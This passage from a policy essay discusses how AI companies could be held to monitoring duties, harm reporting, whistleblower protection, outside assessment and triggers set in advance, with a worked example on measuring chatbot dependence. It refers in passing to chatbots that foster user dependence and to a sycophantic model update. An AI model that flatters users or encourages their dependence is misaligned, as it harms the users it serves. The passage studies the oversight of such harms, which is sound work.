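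A duty to monitor is milder, and fits Casper and colleagues' argument for rules that produce evidence. But a company can comply while measuring the wrong thing. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companion chatbot companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the company has got better at detecting them, or because its classifier flags too many users. A regulator would learn more from a measure it chose itself, such as hospital admissions in a consenting sample of users, though collecting that data would be more expensive.

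Consumer-product rules let a company report a suspected problem without admitting fault, which gives it less reason to wait for certainty. US aviation goes further by usually sparing pilots a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a system run by NASA. Similar rules for AI could protect developers when they report a harm, without shielding them from liability for the injury. If reporting a harm also excused it, injured people would lose their compensation and the company would lose a reason to prevent further harm.

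Employees need protection too, since they often see a problem first. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety if they have reasonable cause to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. In its current policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Neither would clearly cover an employee who thinks a chatbot update is making users dependent but can't point to a catastrophic danger or a broken rule.

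Outside assessors can examine problems that the company would rather not look into. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's, and proposes that legislation should require them. This could be much better than reviewing only what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's scaling policy is more limited, guaranteeing an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that could automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information, or if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company selects them, with the trust's approval.

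To assess the harms of ordinary chatbot use, assessors would need data about users and the power to ask for a randomised comparison, as well as access to the model. Otherwise they could confirm that the company had found no evidence of dependence, but not check whether it had looked properly.

### Triggers written in advance

A company can also set a trigger for action before the data arrive, when nobody knows whose product the result will hurt. A useful trigger specifies the measurement, the result that sets it off, the action and the deadline. A company that says "We will respond if we see concerning levels of dependence", for example, has not specified any of these.

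Suppose the old version of a chatbot encourages dependence in 4% of replayed conversations. Before launching a new version, the developer decides to replay 1,000 conversations with each, and to change the prompt within a day if the new version's rate is at least 2 percentage points higher. If the true rates are the same, the difference will reach that trigger only about 1% of the time. If the new version has doubled the rate to 8%, it will do so about 97% of the time. Before launch, staff can debate whether to lower the trigger to 1 point or raise it to 3 by weighing false alarms against missed increases, without the pressure to protect a successful release.

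Replays are too limited to justify withdrawing the model automatically. For a disruptive mitigation, a trigger could instead require a decision. Once the measure crossed the threshold, senior managers would have a week to either withdraw the model or publish their reasons for keeping it. They could still use their judgement, but it would be harder for them to do nothing unnoticed.

Anthropic's experience shows that advance triggers can fail when nobody can measure them or when the company that wrote them changes them. The first version of its policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its methods and had relied partly on rough predictions. In 2026 it dropped commitments that it thought it could no longer keep alone.

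Anthropic at least publishes each new version of its safety policy with a record of the changes. A developer could go further by filing its triggers with a regulator or an outside assessor and agreeing not to loosen them while a relevant study is running. It could still change them later, but not in response to a result it disliked.

Triggers set in advance also miss harms that nobody thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even following a set of triggers perfectly would not have stopped that month's update. A developer therefore also needs a way for a vague suspicion to start an investigation, and someone with the authority and time to carry it out.
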